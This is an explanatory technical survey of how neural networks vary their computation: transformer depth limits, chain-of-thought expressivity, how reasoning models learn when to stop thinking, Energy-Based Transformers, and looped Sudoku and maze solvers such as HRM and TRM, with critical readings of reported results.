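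To test what transformers learn in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. They used only the 60 permutations of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, since these are enough to make the task as hard as the full version. One group of models had a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each size, they recorded the furthest position in the sequence at which the best model was at least 95% accurate.

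Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. The fitted line predicts that 128 permutations would need about 18 layers. Width helped far less, since doubling it added only about 7 permutations. If that trend continued far beyond the widths they tested, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 12 million to track 128 permutations. This agrees with their theorem that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with n.

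They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Their construction uses 18 layers plus 2 for each doubling of n, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. But it also adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space. This comes to 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for the larger network, where the number of tokens becomes the practical limit before depth does.

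Even logarithmic depth is not enough for the hardest problems in polynomial time, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, unless every such problem can be solved very quickly in parallel, which most researchers doubt.

### What writing tokens adds

Unlike the pairing method, following the cups one instruction at a time requires a transformer to compute each arrangement in a later layer than the previous one, because each arrangement depends on the one before it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how this pushes the tracked state deeper into the network until no layers are left. The early layers can't use a result that first appears in a late layer, even when they process a later token.

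Writing a token solves this problem because the next forward pass reads the token in its first layer. In the cups example, the model can write the current arrangement after each instruction. Each pass then only has to find the last arrangement and the next instruction, and combine them. This takes a small, constant number of layers, so 128 tokens are enough for 128 permutations.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a general version. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine did in one step, and the transformer uses attention to find the most recent record for the part of memory the machine needs next.

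The proof assumes precision proportional to log(n + t) and an idealised transformer. Attention is spread equally over the best-matching tokens, excluding the current one, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The limits on what chain of thought can do hold without these idealisations. One such limit is that a Turing machine can simulate t steps of chain of thought in time roughly proportional to t² + n².

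The power of the model therefore depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input:

| Tokens of chain of thought | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the cup task |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

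As the second row shows, repeating a block of layers about log n times is enough to track the cups, but generating about log n tokens isn't, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible texts of that length is only polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check every token of every possible text in parallel and pick the text that the model would have written, so it can compute anything the model can compute with a chain of thought this short.

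Once transformers have at least n steps of chain of thought, a large enough increase in steps always lets them solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any well-behaved budget r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in any constant multiple of r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in 10n or 1,000n. The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

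Earlier results implied only that a budget of r⁹ is more powerful than a budget of r. Le and colleagues narrow the gap with a proof by contradiction, supposing that raising the budget from r to r^(1+ε) adds nothing. They take a problem that needs a slightly larger budget and lengthen its inputs with blank symbols. The number of steps stays the same but is now smaller relative to the input length, so by the assumption it can be reduced. The transformer can write the blanks itself as part of its chain of thought, which gives a shorter solution to the original problem. Repeating the argument would make every larger budget equivalent to r, including r⁹, which contradicts the earlier results. The proof shows that some problems need the slightly larger budget, but they may not be problems that anyone wants to solve.

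Chain of thought can also be a slow way to do work that layers could do in parallel. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a lookup task in which the network finds the previous occurrence of a token, reads the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. Depth proportional to log k is enough, and it is also necessary if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. A shallow transformer with chain of thought can't parallelize the work this way and can't solve the task efficiently.

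Large language models can use both methods together. By the formula above, a 32-layer model with suitable weights could combine 64 permutations in one pass, so it could track 128 cup instructions by writing one intermediate arrangement and then the final one. The number of tokens would still have to grow in proportion to n, but the model would need only one token for every 64 permutations.

### How a reasoning model sets its own length

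Most of these theorems fix the number of tokens in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the results on simulating arbitrary Turing machines need a different setup, in which computation stops when the transformer writes a special token. Deployed reasoning models work in a similar way. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including one that ends the thinking. Once it writes that token, it moves on to the answer.

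If the marker had the same probability h at every step, the average length would be 1/h tokens, or 1,000 tokens for h = 0.001. Lengths would vary at random, independently of the question. For the length to increase with difficulty, the probability has to depend on the text so far, and be low until the problem is solved and high afterwards.

Developers mostly train this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Those tokens include the marker at the point where it appeared, so nobody has to label the correct length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. Its responses grew much longer during training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics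 competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Movahedi and colleagues object that this way of learning when to halt needs a special training regime and hand-crafted examples of reasoning. The objection about training is fair, but R1-Zero learned without hand-crafted examples.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not encourage brevity, so developers can subtract a small penalty for each token. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.01. They raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. To set the penalty, developers therefore have to judge how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth.

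Users can also influence the length. Many models offer effort settings that make longer or shorter thinking more likely, and some accept a maximum number of tokens. According to a passage that Aaronson quotes, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra at two effort settings, Ultra and Max, to find a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. An effort setting alone is a form of flexibility, because a person chooses it. The computation is adaptive to the extent that the length still varies between questions at the same setting.

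### Whether longer thinking follows difficulty, and when it hurts

Data on thinking length are easy to misread. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, and writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its longer responses are less accurate, but this doesn't show that the extra thinking did harm. Comparing several responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but a response may still be long because the model made an early mistake. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the length directly.

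In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled how long it thought. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the marker that ends it. To lengthen the thinking, they removed that marker when the model wrote it and added the word "Wait". On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, longer thinking raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. Further extensions stopped helping, and the model could fall into repetitive loops.

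*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, varied the difficulty instead. Their puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, which becomes harder with each added disc. The models generated more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they generated fewer, even though they were still under their token limits. If this pattern were general, thinking length would increase with difficulty only for problems the model can solve.

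Critics found flaws in the experiment. Some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A tower of 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves, so at more than two tokens per move the full list would not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Stopping early is sensible when the required answer is too long to write, so it does not show a failure to adapt. These objections are weaker for the smaller puzzles.

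Longer thinking can also lower accuracy on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. One question describes an apple and an orange, mentions a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but models sometimes tried to use the percentage. Gema and colleagues varied the thinking budget and also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted but were more likely to mistake a question for a familiar problem that it resembled.

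These three experiments tested models from 2025, and later models may behave differently. They show that a model that can produce a longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily stop at the right time. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in a different architecture, looped networks, where extra iterations sometimes lower accuracy.

### Written tokens compared with a looped state

A chain of thought and a looped state both carry information from one step to the next, but a chain of thought has a growing memory. Each new token stays available, so the model can return to something it wrote 5,000 tokens earlier. Each new token also has more text to attend to, so the total computation for attention grows roughly with the square of the length. A looped network overwrites its state, so its memory and the computation per iteration stay constant however long it runs.

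This difference hardly matters for the cups, because 7 bits are enough, but it limits what a looped network can do on problems that need a lot of working space. A state of B bits has at most 2ᴮ values, so if the update contains no randomness, the network must eventually reach a fixed point or repeat a cycle, after which running it longer adds nothing. A chain of thought never returns to an earlier state, because each new token makes the text longer.

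However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, whereas a looped network passes its entire state, often thousands of numbers, to the next iteration. Discrete tokens also have an advantage, since choosing one of 120 arrangements removes small numerical errors. In a continuous state, these errors can build up unless the updates pull the state back towards the right attractor.

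Sampling adds a different risk. If each written arrangement has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a list of 128 has about a 12% chance of containing at least one error. But Xu and Sato proved in *To CoT or to Loop?* (2025) that chain of thought with random sampling is better suited than looped transformers to some problems that require approximate counting or sampling, while looped transformers are efficient at deterministic computations with many parallel parts.

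People can read a chain of thought. In the cups example, anyone can check each arrangement against the instruction before it and find the first mistake. Checking a looped network this way requires a decoder that turns each intermediate state into an arrangement. The pairing method would also produce combined permutations, which are harder to follow than a list of arrangements. People can also monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, though the text may leave out some of the computation that produced the answer.

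The two designs also have different signals for when to stop. A looped network can halt when its residual is small. A chain of thought has no residual, because each token changes the text, so the model has to learn when to write the end marker. The nearest equivalent would be to interrupt the thinking at intervals, ask for an answer each time and stop once the answers agree. This uses extra tokens, and neither a stable answer nor a small residual guarantees that the answer is correct.

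## Energy-Based Transformers: predicting by minimising a learned energy

A reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder question, but it computes each token with the same number of layers. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) proposed a language model that can also vary how much computation it uses for a single token. The model learns to assign an energy to any pair of a context and a candidate prediction. To predict, it starts with a random candidate and adjusts it to lower the energy. Yilun Du, a coauthor, had already tried this approach on much smaller problems.

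### Two precursors: IREM and IRED

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained a network to assign an energy to each pair of problem and candidate answer. Their system, IREM, starts with a random answer, adjusts it to lower the energy, and stops when the energy has not changed for several steps. With this halting rule, IREM can in principle determine how much computation it uses.

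IREM trained with five steps per problem, and some of what it learned also worked on larger problems. After training on graphs of up to 10 nodes, it estimated the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes in 15-node graphs with a mean squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.027 on graphs like those in training. The error of a network that answered in one pass rose from 0.12 to 1.41. When adding lists of larger numbers than those in training, IREM had an error of 0.002, compared with 0.16 for the next best method. On matrices that are hard to invert accurately, however, its error was only slightly lower than the next best method's (0.208 against 0.212).

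Extra steps helped most clearly in removing noise from images. At one noise level above the training range, results improved for up to 30 steps, and at a higher level for up to 100. The rise from 30 to 100 may come partly from the step size, which Du and colleagues tuned by hand at test time. They found that harder problems need smaller steps, so covering the same distance takes more of them.

IREM did badly when answers were discrete, as in Sudoku. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, replaced IREM's single energy with a sequence of ten, from smooth to sharp. Their system, IRED, descends each energy in turn, starting from the previous result, and rejects any step that raises the current energy.

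IRED was trained on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. On a harder set with 17 to 34 given digits, it solved 62.1%, compared with 28.6% for the best rival network and 24.6% for IREM. The largest part of the gain came from taking several steps on each energy instead of one, which raised accuracy from 45.1% to 59.7%. A final change to the training raised it to 62.1%. More steps helped much less with matrix inversion, where going from 10 to 40 in total cut the error on hard matrices by only about 2%.

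In IRED, the user sets the number of steps per energy in advance, and every puzzle in a run gets the same number. More steps would not fix every failure, because the network sometimes gave an invalid board a lower energy than the correct solution.

Both lines of work rest on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Du and colleagues illustrate this in the IREM paper with 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of short conditions all hold. Counting the violated conditions is quick, so a small network could compute that count as an energy, which can make the energy easier to learn. Finding an assignment that violates none can take exponential time, under a standard conjecture. Descent on the energy would have to do that search, and Du and colleagues accept that it would take a similar amount of computation.

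The argument is weaker still for predicting the next token. An ordinary language model already scores every candidate token in one pass, and the negative logarithm of a token's probability is itself an energy. Checking a single word of prose is also not obviously easier than predicting it.

### How the model predicts a token

An Energy-Based Transformer, or EBT, predicts the next token of a text as follows:

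1. It draws a random list of 50,277 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the list into probabilities.
2. It turns those probabilities into a vector and feeds this to a transformer along with the context. The transformer outputs one number, the energy.
3. With the weights held fixed, it computes the gradient of the energy with respect to the 50,277 numbers.
4. It moves the list a step against the gradient and returns to the second stage.

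The probabilities after the last step are the model's prediction. The model can also repeat the procedure from several random starts and keep the candidate with the lowest energy, which is a form of breadth scaling for each token.

An EBT has little in common with Energy Transformer, despite the similar name. In Energy Transformer, the gradient of an energy defines the layer. An EBT uses a nearly standard transformer to compute the energy, and gradient descent changes only the candidate prediction.

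### Training through the descent

The prediction depends on the weights only through the slope of the energy, so training requires calculating how that slope changes with the weights. Suppose the energy is ½(y − w)², where y is the prediction and w is the only weight, and the model takes one step of size ½ from y = 0. The slope there is −w, so the prediction is w/2. Finding how the prediction changes with w means differentiating the slope, which is already a derivative, so the result is a second derivative. In a real model the full matrix of second derivatives would be enormous, but training needs only its product with one vector, which takes about as much computation as another gradient.

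The same example shows that a model trained with few steps can be right after those steps but wrong once it converges. If the right answer is 4, training with one step pushes w to 8, because one step then lands exactly on 4. But the minimum of the energy is at 8, so a second step would move the prediction to 6, and further steps would bring it closer to 8.

Du and colleagues anticipated this problem in IREM and added a replay buffer, which reuses the end points of earlier runs as starting points. In the example, some runs would start at 4, and training would require them to stay there. A more flexible energy can meet both demands by being steep at 0 and flat at 4.

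Gladstone and colleagues trained two versions of the EBT. S1, which they used for many of their scaling experiments, takes two steps and learns from the error after each. Its network also receives the step number as input, so the two steps can follow different energies. S2, which they used for experiments on extra computation in text, takes two or three steps, chosen at random, on a single energy. It adds a replay buffer, random noise and random step sizes. Training with more than three steps was unstable.

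Training takes a lot of compute even with two steps. An ordinary transformer with N weights needs about 6N FLOPs per training token. Each EBT step needs about 10N: 2N to compute the energy, 4N for its gradient and 4N for the second derivatives. The model also processes every position twice, once as a real token and once as a prediction, which doubles the total to 20N per step. Two steps therefore take 40N, 6.7 times as much as an ordinary transformer. Gladstone and colleagues describe these figures as approximate.

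Training can avoid some of this memory use and computation. When IREM sent gradients back through only the last step, training used about a third of the memory and the error did not rise. IRED trains the gradient of the energy to match noise added to a correct answer, so it never differentiates through a sequence of steps. Fitting the gradient still requires a single second derivative.

### Faster scaling, from a worse starting point

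Gladstone and colleagues mainly compared the EBT with Transformer++, an improved version of the standard transformer. The text models had between 6 million and 396 million weights, not counting the vocabulary embeddings, and most were trained on 256-token passages from RedPajama-V2, a collection of web text. The team varied the amount of data, batch size, depth, width, number of weights and FLOPs, and report that the EBT improved faster than Transformer++ as each of the six increased.

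The largest figure, a scaling rate up to 35% higher, is for data. It held in a longer run with 49-million-weight models, which covered about 131 billion tokens, judging by its settings. The advantage was slight for weights and FLOPs. In a blog post also titled *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone adds that EBTs still performed worse than ordinary transformers on those two measures at the sizes tested. The case for EBTs therefore depends on them overtaking ordinary transformers at some larger scale.

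The blog post also treats the 35% as a gain in data efficiency, so that an EBT would need less than 20 trillion tokens to match a transformer trained on 30 trillion. But the 35% is a difference in slopes, and the data saved also depends on where the two models' scaling lines cross. If both models improve steadily with the logarithm of the data and are level at 1 billion tokens, a slope 35% steeper lets the EBT match the 30-trillion-token transformer with about 2 trillion. If they are level only at 30 trillion, the EBT needs all 30 trillion tokens too.

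An EBT could also need less data but more computation to train. At 6.7 times the computation per token, an EBT of the same size would have to reach the same loss with less than 15% of the tokens to reduce total training computation. With two-thirds of the tokens, it would still use about 4.4 times as much.

Results on video follow the same pattern. In next-frame prediction, the EBT improved 33% faster with width and 34% faster with the number of weights, but its loss was higher at small sizes. The study's largest training run used about 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1,300 hours on one A100 processor. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to perform better at the scale of modern language models, which train on roughly a thousand times more data, but they could not test this.

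In the follow-up *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) trained somewhat larger models, with 268 million to 1.03 billion weights. These models use the energy to adjust a hidden state, from which an ordinary output layer predicts the token. They had lower error than GPT-style transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and the gap widened with model size.

The amount of data saved is unclear. Pu and colleagues report that their 12-layer model needed 4.5 billion tokens to match a transformer trained on 7 billion, a difference of 2.5 billion, but they put the saving at 0.67 billion. Comparing the models by tokens also favours their design, because it ignores the extra computation their model needs for each token to process another hidden state and compute a gradient. They plot curves for fixed amounts of computation only for their own models, so the curves don't show which design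 is better when both use the same amount.

### What extra steps and extra candidates add

To test extra computation on text, Gladstone and colleagues trained S2 models for a million updates, or about 33 billion tokens. They give the model size as 6 million weights, their smallest, in the description of the experiment, but as "small", their name for the 49-million-weight size, in the accompanying list of settings. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

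On text unlike the training data, extra computation improved the EBT's results by up to 29% over its own results with minimal computation. The abstract describes this as 29% more than the Transformer++, but that model is an ordinary transformer, which can't take another step on the same token, so its gain was zero by design. The 29% figure doesn't show what an ordinary transformer could do with the same amount of computation, for instance with more layers.

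The most detailed results come from Dyck Languages, a test of matching brackets. Extra steps alone reduced perplexity by 7.2%, and combining them with choosing the lowest-energy candidate reduced it by 18.7%. These gains depended heavily on the training method. When the model was trained without random step sizes, extra steps made its predictions 1.5% worse, and the combination improved them by only 0.2%. When it was trained without random noise, extra steps alone improved predictions by 17.2%, and choosing among candidates added no further improvement.

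Choosing the best of five candidates became more useful as training went on, with the gain rising from 4–8% to 10–14%. Gladstone and colleagues project this trend to the data scale of Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, but they report in their appendix that it appeared only on the bracket test, not on the other benchmarks. Early in training, choosing from ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two, probably because a wider search is more likely to find a bad prediction with low energy.

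An independent test found almost no benefit from choosing by energy. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, used a six-layer S2 model to generate eight candidates for each token of 33,000 documents from RedPajama-V2. Keeping the lowest-energy candidate reduced perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02%. Even averaging all eight reduced it by only 0.094%, which suggests that the candidates were nearly identical, so choosing between them could make little difference. A separate memory of how similar passages had continued, used to score tokens, reduced perplexity by 1.74%.

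This isn't an exact replication, because the model had trained for 105,000 updates instead of a million and the test text came from the same collection as the training text. Gladstone and colleagues found the largest gains on unfamiliar text, with a roughly linear trend across five datasets. Still, the two results together give little reason to expect energy-based selection to help much on ordinary text at this scale.

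The EBT also did relatively well on unfamiliar text when the ordinary transformer had fitted the training text better:

| Text | Perplexity, Transformer++ | Perplexity, EBT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 (training collection) | 31.36 | 33.43 | +7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.6 | 43.3 | −13% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 52.3 | 53.1 | +2% |
| BigBench elementary mathematics | 79.8 | 72.6 | −9% |
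| BigBench Dyck Languages (brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 | −5% |

These numbers measure how well each model predicts the text of the problems and answers, not how many problems it solves. Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity because models this small get few answers right. They also found that the models were too small to benefit from chain of thought, so the experiments don't compare the two ways of using extra computation.

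The results on images are stronger. Gladstone and colleagues trained an EBT to remove noise from photographs and compared it with a diffusion transformer, a network that removes noise in many small steps. At twice the training noise level, the EBT had a mean squared error of 305, compared with 719 for the diffusion transformer, and used 3 forward passes instead of 300. These counts exclude the gradient computation in each EBT step, but even with it the EBT would use far less computation.

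The EBT did worse at generating images from captions. When a dataset contained hundreds of pictures with similar captions, such as giraffes with long necks, the model often produced a blurred mixture. Gladstone and colleagues attribute this to training that shapes the energy into a single bowl around the correct answer. If there are many correct answers, the bowls merge and the lowest point lies somewhere between those answers.

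### Whether the model runs until convergence

The abstract of *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, as published by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes prediction as energy minimisation "until convergence". But the paper's inference procedure doesn't test for convergence. It runs for a set number of steps from a set number of random starts, both chosen by the user beforehand. IREM, three years earlier, had a convergence test.

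The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the energy falls, since unlike IRED it doesn't reject steps that raise it. Its step sizes range from 5 to 500 for text and reach 30,000 for video. Gladstone and colleagues found these values by trial, because smaller ones made training unstable. For S1 models, convergence is hard even to define, because the energy can change between the first step and the second. Pu and colleagues, who like Chen and colleagues define the energy on a hidden state, trained their models with a single step.

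No experiment in the EBT paper shows the model taking more steps on harder inputs. Extra computation helped more on unfamiliar text, but the experimenters chose how much to use. In Movahedi and colleagues' terms for looped networks, the EBT is flexible, but nobody has yet shown that it is adaptive.

The energy might help decide when to stop. On sample sentences, it fell quickly for predictable tokens such as "the" and "but", while for "fox" and "problem" it stayed higher and did not settle. A halting rule could give such tokens more steps, but many words are hard to predict because the sentence could continue in several ways. More computation can't remove that uncertainty, so a rule that kept going while the energy was high could use most of its steps on the tokens they help least.

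## Equilibrium Reasoners: which fixed point the network reaches

Unlike the Energy-Based Transformer, a group of small puzzle solvers from 2025 and 2026 apply the same few layers hundreds or thousands of times. Many of their runs settle, but sometimes on a wrong grid, so these networks have to reach the right fixed point as well as run for long enough.

### HRM, TRM and the learned halting head

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has 27 million weights in two four-layer transformers. The faster one updates its state twice while the slower one's state stays fixed. The slower one then updates once, which gives the faster one a new fixed point to move towards. Wang and colleagues chose this design because ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early, after which further steps change nothing. Two rounds of these updates make a segment of 24 effective layers, and a run has up to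 16 segments. After training on 1,000 puzzles of each kind, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard.

A halting head is a small extra output that determines when the network stops. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016) used one in recurrent networks, with a penalty for long runs. HRM's halting head has no such penalty. After each segment, it estimates the chance that the current answer is correct and the best chance achievable by continuing, and the network stops when the first estimate is higher.

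In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reduced HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 5 million weights. The network updates a working state six times, then uses it to revise the current answer. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. A version with four layers and fewer repeats solved only 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on the small training set. TRM's halting head estimates only whether the current answer is correct.

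For their main scores, both systems ran all 16 segments on every test puzzle. They used the head during training to replace puzzles that looked solved with new ones, and HRM averaged fewer than two segments per Sudoku this way. Wang and colleagues also let a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles halt early at test time, and it lost little accuracy.

HRM became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring each task's rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden tasks from the first version of the test, compared with 41% on public ones. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repetition mattered more. A second segment added 13 points, and eight segments doubled the single-segment score. Most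 of that benefit came from training, since a network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one.

Researchers disagree about whether these networks reach fixed points. HRM's training method assumes that they do, because at a fixed point the last updates alone are enough to estimate the gradient. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM applies this shortcut after only four updates, when the residual is still well above zero. TRM computes the gradient through seven updates, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5% when it used HRM's shortcut. Replacing TRM's loop with a solver for finding a true fixed point also made the results worse. A good score therefore doesn't require exact convergence. But a network can have attractors without reaching them exactly, and there is good evidence that HRM has attractors at wrong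 answers.

### How HRM settles on a wrong grid

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, recorded HRM's state after every segment and plotted the two directions in which it varied most. Averaged over the test puzzles, the error falls smoothly. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The average looks smooth because the sudden drop comes at different segments on different puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM steadily reduces the number of wrong cells over 16 segments while a plain transformer stays above 30, but this steady decline may also hide sudden drops on individual puzzles.

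HRM solves some puzzles within a few segments. On others it lingers near a wrong state before jumping to the solution, wanders without settling, or converges to a wrong answer. To test whether the wrong states attract the network, Ren and Liu took a puzzle on which HRM lingered and started the network from many points around the wrong state and the correct one. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct state, but when it started nearer the wrong state, it moved there and stayed for many segments or the rest of the run.

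Ren and Liu also counted rule violations, adding one for each surplus copy of a digit in a row, column or box. Along the straight line from the wrong state to the correct one, this count rises slightly and then drops to zero, so the wrong state resembles a shallow local minimum of an energy. They say it is premature to conclude that HRM minimises such a count. The ridge appears only in a two-dimensional slice of a state with more than 40,000 numbers, so another path from the wrong state to the correct one may avoid it.

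A run of 16 segments is too short to tell a permanent trap from a long delay. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) followed two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus and found that more than two-thirds of the apparent failures at 16 steps were unfinished computations. But permanent traps do exist. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives 51 computer-assisted certificates for small networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku, each for a wrong attracting fixed point that disappears when the input conditioning changes. The cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such traps are, and removing a trap doesn't guarantee that the network then finds the right answer.

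If HRM gets stuck because of the path it happens to take, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu permuted the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, ran HRM on them and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with a change to the training data gave 96.9%.

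Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. Relabelling the digits doesn't change a puzzle's logic, so it shouldn't affect a solver that relies on logic alone. But conventional Sudoku programs guess too, and their running time can depend on the order they try the digits in. They still always reach the solution because they detect a contradiction and undo the guess that caused it. HRM seems to lack a reliable way of doing this, which is a more specific fault than guessing.

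HRM can also fail because the correct answer is not a fixed point. On very easy puzzles, with one row or even one cell missing, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to training only on hard puzzles, which gives the network little training in keeping a nearly finished grid unchanged. They added to the training data a copy of each puzzle with some blanks filled in, which removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%. On Maze-Hard, most failures came from unstable correct answers rather than wrong attractors.

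### From 42 different layers to a loop

Huang and colleagues asked which features make a looped solver work. They started with an ordinary feed-forward network, which runs each layer once, and turned it into a TRM-style network one change at a time. They trained all the networks on the same Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Effective layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
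|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different layers, run once | 105.6 | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 layers, run 21 times | 5.0 | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 16 times as deep, trained in segments | 5.0 | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| With fast and slow states | 5.0 | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| With a halting head in training | 5.0 | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The feed-forward network fits almost all of its training puzzles but fails on nearly all new ones, so it has mostly memorised the training set. A network that repeats two layers fits the training puzzles about equally well and solves 12 times as many new ones. Both networks use the same data, type of layer and number of layer applications. Huang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for the feed-forward networks, and none closed the gap.

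The comparison does not hold the number of weights constant. The feed-forward network has 21 times as many, which gives it more room to memorise 1,000 puzzles and their variants. Test accuracy was 3.3% with 21 different layers run twice, and 4.8% with 6 layers run seven times. We can't tell from these intermediate designs whether repetition or having fewer weights explains the difference, because each design has more repetition and fewer weights than the one before it.

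A small network is not enough by itself, because a feed-forward network with only four layers, and so roughly 10 million weights, scored 1.8%. But that network is also shallow, so the comparison still needs a control with 42 different but much narrower layers and 5 million weights in total. If that network also scored near 2%, repetition would clearly be the cause of the gain.

The next row of the table changes the depth and the training method together, and further runs show how much each contributes. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 32.6% to 51.3%. At 16 times the depth, computing the gradient through the whole run needed too much memory. Computing it only for the last part of the run gave 51.8%, hardly better than doubling the depth. Scoring the answer after each of 16 segments, but updating the weights only once at the end, gave 47.1%. Updating them after every segment gave 74.7%.

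In this last method, each segment starts from the state the network reached in the previous one but uses the updated weights. The network therefore learns to improve the states it actually produces. When the weights change only at the end, every early, half-finished state is trained to match the final answer at once, and Huang and colleagues argue that these objectives conflict. Scoring only the last five of the 16 points raised accuracy to 57.5%, which supports their account.

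The small gain from fast and slow states depends on how the gradient is computed. When the gradient covered a whole segment, adding the second state lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.8%. When it covered only the last third, adding the second state raised accuracy from 67.2% to 75.4%. The halting head also worked much better with two states (84.8%) than with one (73.9%). The size of each gain therefore depends on which other changes have already been made.

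Halting affects which puzzles the network trains on, because puzzles that the halting head classifies as solved leave the batch early and the rest get more iterations. When Huang and colleagues made halting perfectly accurate during training, by stopping work on each puzzle as soon as the true answer appeared, test accuracy collapsed to 13.6%. The network overfitted and learned to answer the training puzzles in almost a single step, so it got little practice at refining an answer.

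### Random starting states and noise

HRM and TRM start every run from the same state, so training shapes the update mainly along the paths that lead from there. An Equilibrium Reasoner, or EqR, is a TRM-style network with two changes to its training. It starts each run from a random state, and it adds a little noise to every update:

z(k+1) = z(k) + (1 − λ)(f(z(k); x) − z(k)) + βε

Here ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damping factor λ shortens each step. Without noise, damping doesn't move the fixed points, because the residual is zero there, but it can stop a state from flipping back and forth. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.05 and β = 0.01. If the original update multiplied the displacement from a fixed point by −1, the state would flip forever. With λ = 0.05, the multiplier becomes −0.9 and the state converges.

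Random starts train the network to solve the same puzzle from many initial states. They also match test-time conditions if a user tries several starting states. Noise along the path can move a run out of a shallow wrong attractor, and it trains the network to return to a correct answer after a small disturbance.

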